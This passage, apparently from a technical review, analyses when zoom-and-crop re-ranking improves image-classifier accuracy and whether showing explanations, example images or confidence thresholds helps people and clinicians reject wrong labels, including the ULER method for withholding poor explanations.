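| None | 753 | 752 | 38 | 39 | 5.2% |

The crop broke a similar share of correct answers in every row. As the first view improved, there were fewer errors to correct, so the same crop went from a gain of 24.6 points to a loss of 0.1. The formula for corrected and broken labels predicts this pattern, which appeared even though the crop was perfectly located throughout.

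Zooming can still help at full resolution. On V\*, where the objects are very small, the crop added 11 points for this model and about 15 for another.

Ge and colleagues then tested whether the crop helps because it contains new detail. They took the mistakes that a crop had corrected and replaced the crop with an enlargement of the shrunken image, which contains no pixels the model hadn't already received. At the 17-fold reduction, the enlargement still corrected 47% to 73% of these mistakes, depending on the model and dataset. Enlarging a random region of the same size corrected only 1% to 3%.

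So a second look at the same pixels can supply evidence that the model failed to extract the first time. The independence argument depends on what information the model has already used, not on whether the two views share pixels. This also supports the idea behind Guided Zoom that a close-up of the right region can help, but not the further claim that the region has to match past evidence.

These results depend on knowing where to look. When the models drew their own boxes on the most heavily shrunken images, the boxes covered the target for only 19% to 62% of the questions. With these boxes, 33% to 78% of the mistakes that a crop at the marked region had corrected remained uncorrected by every second look that Ge and colleagues tried. Locating the target more accurately would therefore often help more than sharpening the crop.

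### Conditions for a gain

Distribution shift changes every term in the formula. It usually lowers accuracy, which leaves fewer correct labels to break and often more headroom. If accuracy fell to 0.40 with a headroom of 0.25, a re-ranker that corrected 30% of the headroom could break almost 19% of the correct labels without lowering overall accuracy. But the shift can also make the re-ranker worse at telling the classes apart, so more headroom doesn't guarantee a gain. Matching patches improved accuracy on sketches, but averaging over zooms reduced it.

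| Condition | A gain is more likely if | Supporting result | How firm the support is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headroom | The base classifier makes many correctable mistakes | In the tests by Ge and colleagues, corrections fell from 270 to 38 as the first view improved, and the gain disappeared | Firm for the formula; the steady rate of broken answers comes from one model on one dataset |
| Strength of the base model | It has left much of the evidence unused | Guided Zoom added 3.1 points to a ResNet-101 on birds and 1.2 to the stronger MA-CNN | Moderate; PCNN shows a similar pattern, but headroom explains part of it |
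| Independence | The second score contains information the first has missed | PCNN's comparator, built from one bird classifier, raised another (ViT-B/16) above the accuracy of either | Firm as mathematics, weak as measurement; averaging the two classifiers might do as well |
| Localisation | The crop contains the relevant detail and the model keeps the full image | In the tests by Tiwari and colleagues, a random crop added 1 point on attribute questions and the marked box added almost 30 | Firm for small details; weak for the loss of context, which rests on small tests |
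| Combination rule | The weights reflect how reliable each score is and how much the scores overlap | On dogs, PCNN's comparator lowered accuracy by 2.4 points alone and raised it by 0.5 when multiplied by the base probability | Firm that the rule matters; no single rule was best in every test |
| Distribution shift | The check still works on the new kind of image | In the tests by Taesiri and colleagues, averaging over zooms added 1.6 points for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and cost 5.1 on sketches | Firm that the effect can reverse; predicting the direction takes labelled images of the new kind |

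## Whether showing the evidence helps people reject wrong outputs

In the methods described so far, a program turns the evidence into a score or a new label. A system can also show the evidence to a person, who then decides whether to accept the label. The chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues had no human readers, so it did not test whether a radiologist would spot errors that the enrichment score missed.

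### The accept-or-reject task

Experiments usually test this with a yes-or-no question. A participant sees a photograph, the classifier's label and some kind of explanation, such as training images of the predicted class, and decides whether the label is right. If $a$ is the share of labels that are right, $A$ the share of right labels that people accept, and $R$ the share of wrong labels that they reject, then the share of good decisions is

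$$aA + (1-a)R$$

Someone who accepts every label has $A = 1$ and $R = 0$, so they score $a$. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, they score 90% without looking at the photographs. A more careful person who accepts 90% of the right labels and rejects 60% of the wrong ones scores only 87%. An explanation that led people to accept every label would therefore look like an improvement unless the researchers reported $A$ and $R$ separately.

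Many experiments use equal numbers of right and wrong labels, so a person who accepts everything scores 50%. The score is then $(A+R)/2$, which is also the failure-detection AUROC of the person's yes-or-no answers, because AUROC counts ties as one half.

### Examples that make errors convincing

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen tested the explanations from their patch-matching methods, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, on people recruited online. They kept the results of 354 participants for ImageNet and 355 for birds, about 60 for each type of explanation. All participants saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and before each decision they saw a few typical pictures of the predicted class.

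Most groups then saw up to five training images that had led the classifier to its label. For EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, one group also saw boxes around the matching patches and another group saw the images without boxes. About half of the labels were wrong. Some of the figures in the last two columns follow from the overall accuracy and the share of labels that people accepted:

| Explanation | ImageNet: good decisions | Birds: good decisions | Birds: right labels accepted | Birds: wrong labels rejected |
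|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 81.56% | 65.50% | 89.9% | 41.2% |
| Nearest whole images | 75.76% | 64.75% | 96.3% | 33.2% |
| EMD-Corr, no boxes | 77.72% | 64.12% | 92.9% | 35.4% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes | 78.87% | 67.64% | 84.9% | 50.3% |
| CHM-Corr, no boxes | 77.56% | 65.72% | 92.7% | 38.8% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes | 77.23% | 69.72% | 86.0% | 53.5% |

People who saw the nearest whole images accepted two thirds of the wrong bird labels, more than people who saw no explanation. The search picks these images because they resemble the photograph, so they look convincing whether or not the label is right. For example, 13 participants in this group accepted the label "Caspian tern" for a photograph of an elegant tern.

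However, each group judged the mistakes of a different classifier, and some classifiers may make more obvious mistakes than others. Comparing the same method with and without boxes avoids this problem. On birds, the boxes improved decisions by 3.5 points for EMD-Corr and 4.0 for CHM-Corr. With boxes, people rejected about 15 points more of the wrong labels, but also 7 or 8 points more of the right ones. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest that boxes around patches of background made people doubt the label, which would mean the boxes helped by exposing weak evidence.

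On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and the group without any explanation did best. Most people already know what everyday objects look like, and the extra images may only have made them doubt their own judgement. When two classifiers labelled a tow truck "cab", everyone who saw no training images rejected the label, but three of the six people who saw them accepted it.

### Showing the alternatives

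Nguyen and colleagues thought that people accepted wrong labels because they saw images of only the predicted class. Someone who sees five Caspian terns, for example, may not know that elegant terns exist. The PCNN study therefore compared showing people five images of the predicted class with showing them one image from each of the five most likely classes.

In the 2022 experiment, people who saw the nearest whole images accepted 66.8% of the wrong bird labels. To motivate its study, the paper mistakenly gives this rate as 81.5%, which is the share of all labels, right and wrong, that these people accepted.

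Sixty people without special knowledge of birds took part, and each judged 30 photographs:

| | Five images of the predicted class | One image from each of five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 27 |
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Good decisions overall | 54.55% | 64.58% |

Some of the 10-point overall gain comes from the mix of labels. By chance, 53% of the labels in the first group were wrong, compared with 50% in the second. With equal numbers of right and wrong labels, the first group would have scored 56.6%, and the gain would have been about 8 points.

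The alternatives helped people tell wrong labels from right ones, rather than just making them reject more labels overall. If the first group had rejected extra labels at random until it accepted only 79.78% of the right ones, it would have rejected about 32% of the wrong ones, compared with the second group's 49%. The second group still accepted about half of the wrong labels. The study also had no group without images, so it doesn't show that the alternatives are better than no explanation.

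The result also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The full PCNN system labels 88.59% of bird photographs correctly, so 1,000 labels would include about 886 right ones and 114 wrong ones. If people behaved as they did in the study, the outcomes would be:

| Policy | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 114 | 0 | 88.6% |
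| Images of the predicted class | 89 | 80 | 83.1% |
| Images of five classes | 58 | 179 | 76.3% |

The ranking reverses, and accepting every label gives the most good decisions. Compared with images of the predicted class, the alternatives lead people to accept 31 fewer errors but reject 99 more correct labels. That is worthwhile if accepting an error does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct label, as it may in medicine. The projection is rough, because people who rarely see errors would probably reject fewer labels.

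### People compared with a confidence threshold

The participants in the 2022 study could see the classifier's confidence, so they could have ignored everything else and accepted only the labels above some threshold. The accuracies that Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen report at different thresholds show how well this would have worked. The table uses thresholds that accept roughly as many right labels as people did:

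| Task and classifier | Decision made by | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | People, no explanation | 90% | 41% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | Confidence of at least 0.75 | 90% | 62% |
| Birds, CHM-Corr | People, with boxes | 86% | 53% |
| Birds, CHM-Corr | Confidence of at least 0.50 | 89% | 60% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | People, no explanation | 92% | 71% |
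| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Confidence of at least 0.55 | 91% | 58% |

The threshold did better than people on birds, even when they had the most helpful explanation in the study, but people without any explanation did better than the threshold on ImageNet. Participants' prior knowledge seems to have mattered more than the explanations. The study didn't include ornithologists, who might well beat the threshold on birds.

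The same paper tests a division of labour in which the classifier's label stands if its confidence is high enough, and people accept or reject the rest. Averaged over four classifiers, this raised the share of good decisions on ImageNet from 85.83% for the classifier alone to 87.94%. On birds, the share went from 86.78% to 86.80%.

These figures count rejecting a wrong label as a good decision even though nobody has found the right one, so they aren't classification accuracies. The figure for the classifier alone seems to count rejections in the same way. For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accepting every label with confidence of at least 0.45 and rejecting the rest gives 86.2% good decisions, close to the reported 86.11%. If rejections are counted this way, asking people about the doubtful bird labels was no better than rejecting them all.

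The size of the ImageNet gain is also uncertain. The experiment deliberately included many wrong labels, so about 90% of the low-confidence ResNet-50 labels that people judged were wrong, compared with about 63% in the full test set. The calculation applies people's accuracy in the experiment to the full test set, which could overstate or understate the gain, depending on how well people recognise right labels when confidence is low.

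### Clinicians and a biased model

Lay participants may do badly on birds because they can't judge the evidence. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested people who can judge the evidence they are shown. Their randomised survey asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians received AI predictions with image-based explanations, and 231 received predictions alone.

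The summary of *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that diagnostic accuracy was 4.4% higher with a standard model and its explanations than without AI, but 11.3% lower with a systematically biased model. Explanations did not offset the harm from the biased model. The 4.4% gain is for predictions and explanations together, so by itself it doesn't show that the explanations helped.

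This is the clearest evidence against relying on explanations as a safeguard, because the participants were professionals and the bias was a fault that an explanation should expose. To benefit from an explanation, a clinician has to notice that the model relied on something medically irrelevant and then give its prediction less weight. A hospital that had tested only the standard model would have found a benefit and missed this problem. However, the cases were written descriptions, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients.

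People may also find it hard to tell from a saliency map that a prediction is wrong. In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed people maps for an animal classifier's four most likely classes and asked which map belonged to the true class. People chose correctly 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM and 35.8% with contrastive excitation backpropagation, the method behind Guided Zoom, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

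In another survey, participants saw saliency maps for misclassified animals and rated how far the maps justified the mistake. Average ratings for the nine saliency methods ranged from 3.11 to 3.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, so participants leaned slightly toward finding the mistake justified. Each survey had only 20 to 25 responses, so this is weak evidence.

### Rejecting poor explanations

If people accept errors because of misleading explanations, a program could try to withhold those explanations. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reject Low-Quality Explanations via User Feedback*, propose a method for this called ULER. It works with explanations that give each input feature an importance $z_i$, and it learns from people's ratings as follows:

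1. People rate a set of explanations as good or poor, and mark the features whose importance seems wrong.
2. The program creates more examples by slightly changing some of the importances. In a good explanation, it changes only those that people marked as wrong, and in a poor one, only those that they didn't mark. The rating stays the same.
3. A simple classifier learns to predict the rating from the list of importances.
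4. For a new input, the system withholds both the prediction and its explanation if the predicted quality is below a threshold.

Stradiotti and colleagues tested ULER on people's ratings of explanations for a model that estimates the chance that a football shot will produce a goal. They collected five ratings for each of 1,050 explanations and kept only the 149 participants who passed quality checks. ULER ranked good explanations above poor ones with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.51 for an adapted version of PASTA, an earlier measure of how people perceive explanations. ULER's AUROC was higher on eight standard datasets, between 0.75 and 0.93, but those ratings came from comparing each explanation with one from a second model, not from people.

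None of these AUROCs measures failure detection, because an explanation counts as poor when a person finds it unconvincing, even if the prediction is correct. Stradiotti and colleagues give the example of a program that correctly advises a doctor to take no action on a skin lesion but cites the lesion's size, which the doctor considers irrelevant. The doctor distrusts the advice and orders unnecessary tests. ULER would withhold this prediction even though it is correct.

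A wrong prediction can also have a convincing explanation. If a classifier labels an elegant tern "Caspian tern" because of its unusually thick bill, a person may find that reason sensible. ULER would then accept the wrong prediction, and in a system that shows only convincing explanations, the remaining errors would all look convincing too. Stradiotti and colleagues expect ULER to make the accepted predictions only slightly more accurate, and suggest combining it with a method that rejects likely errors.
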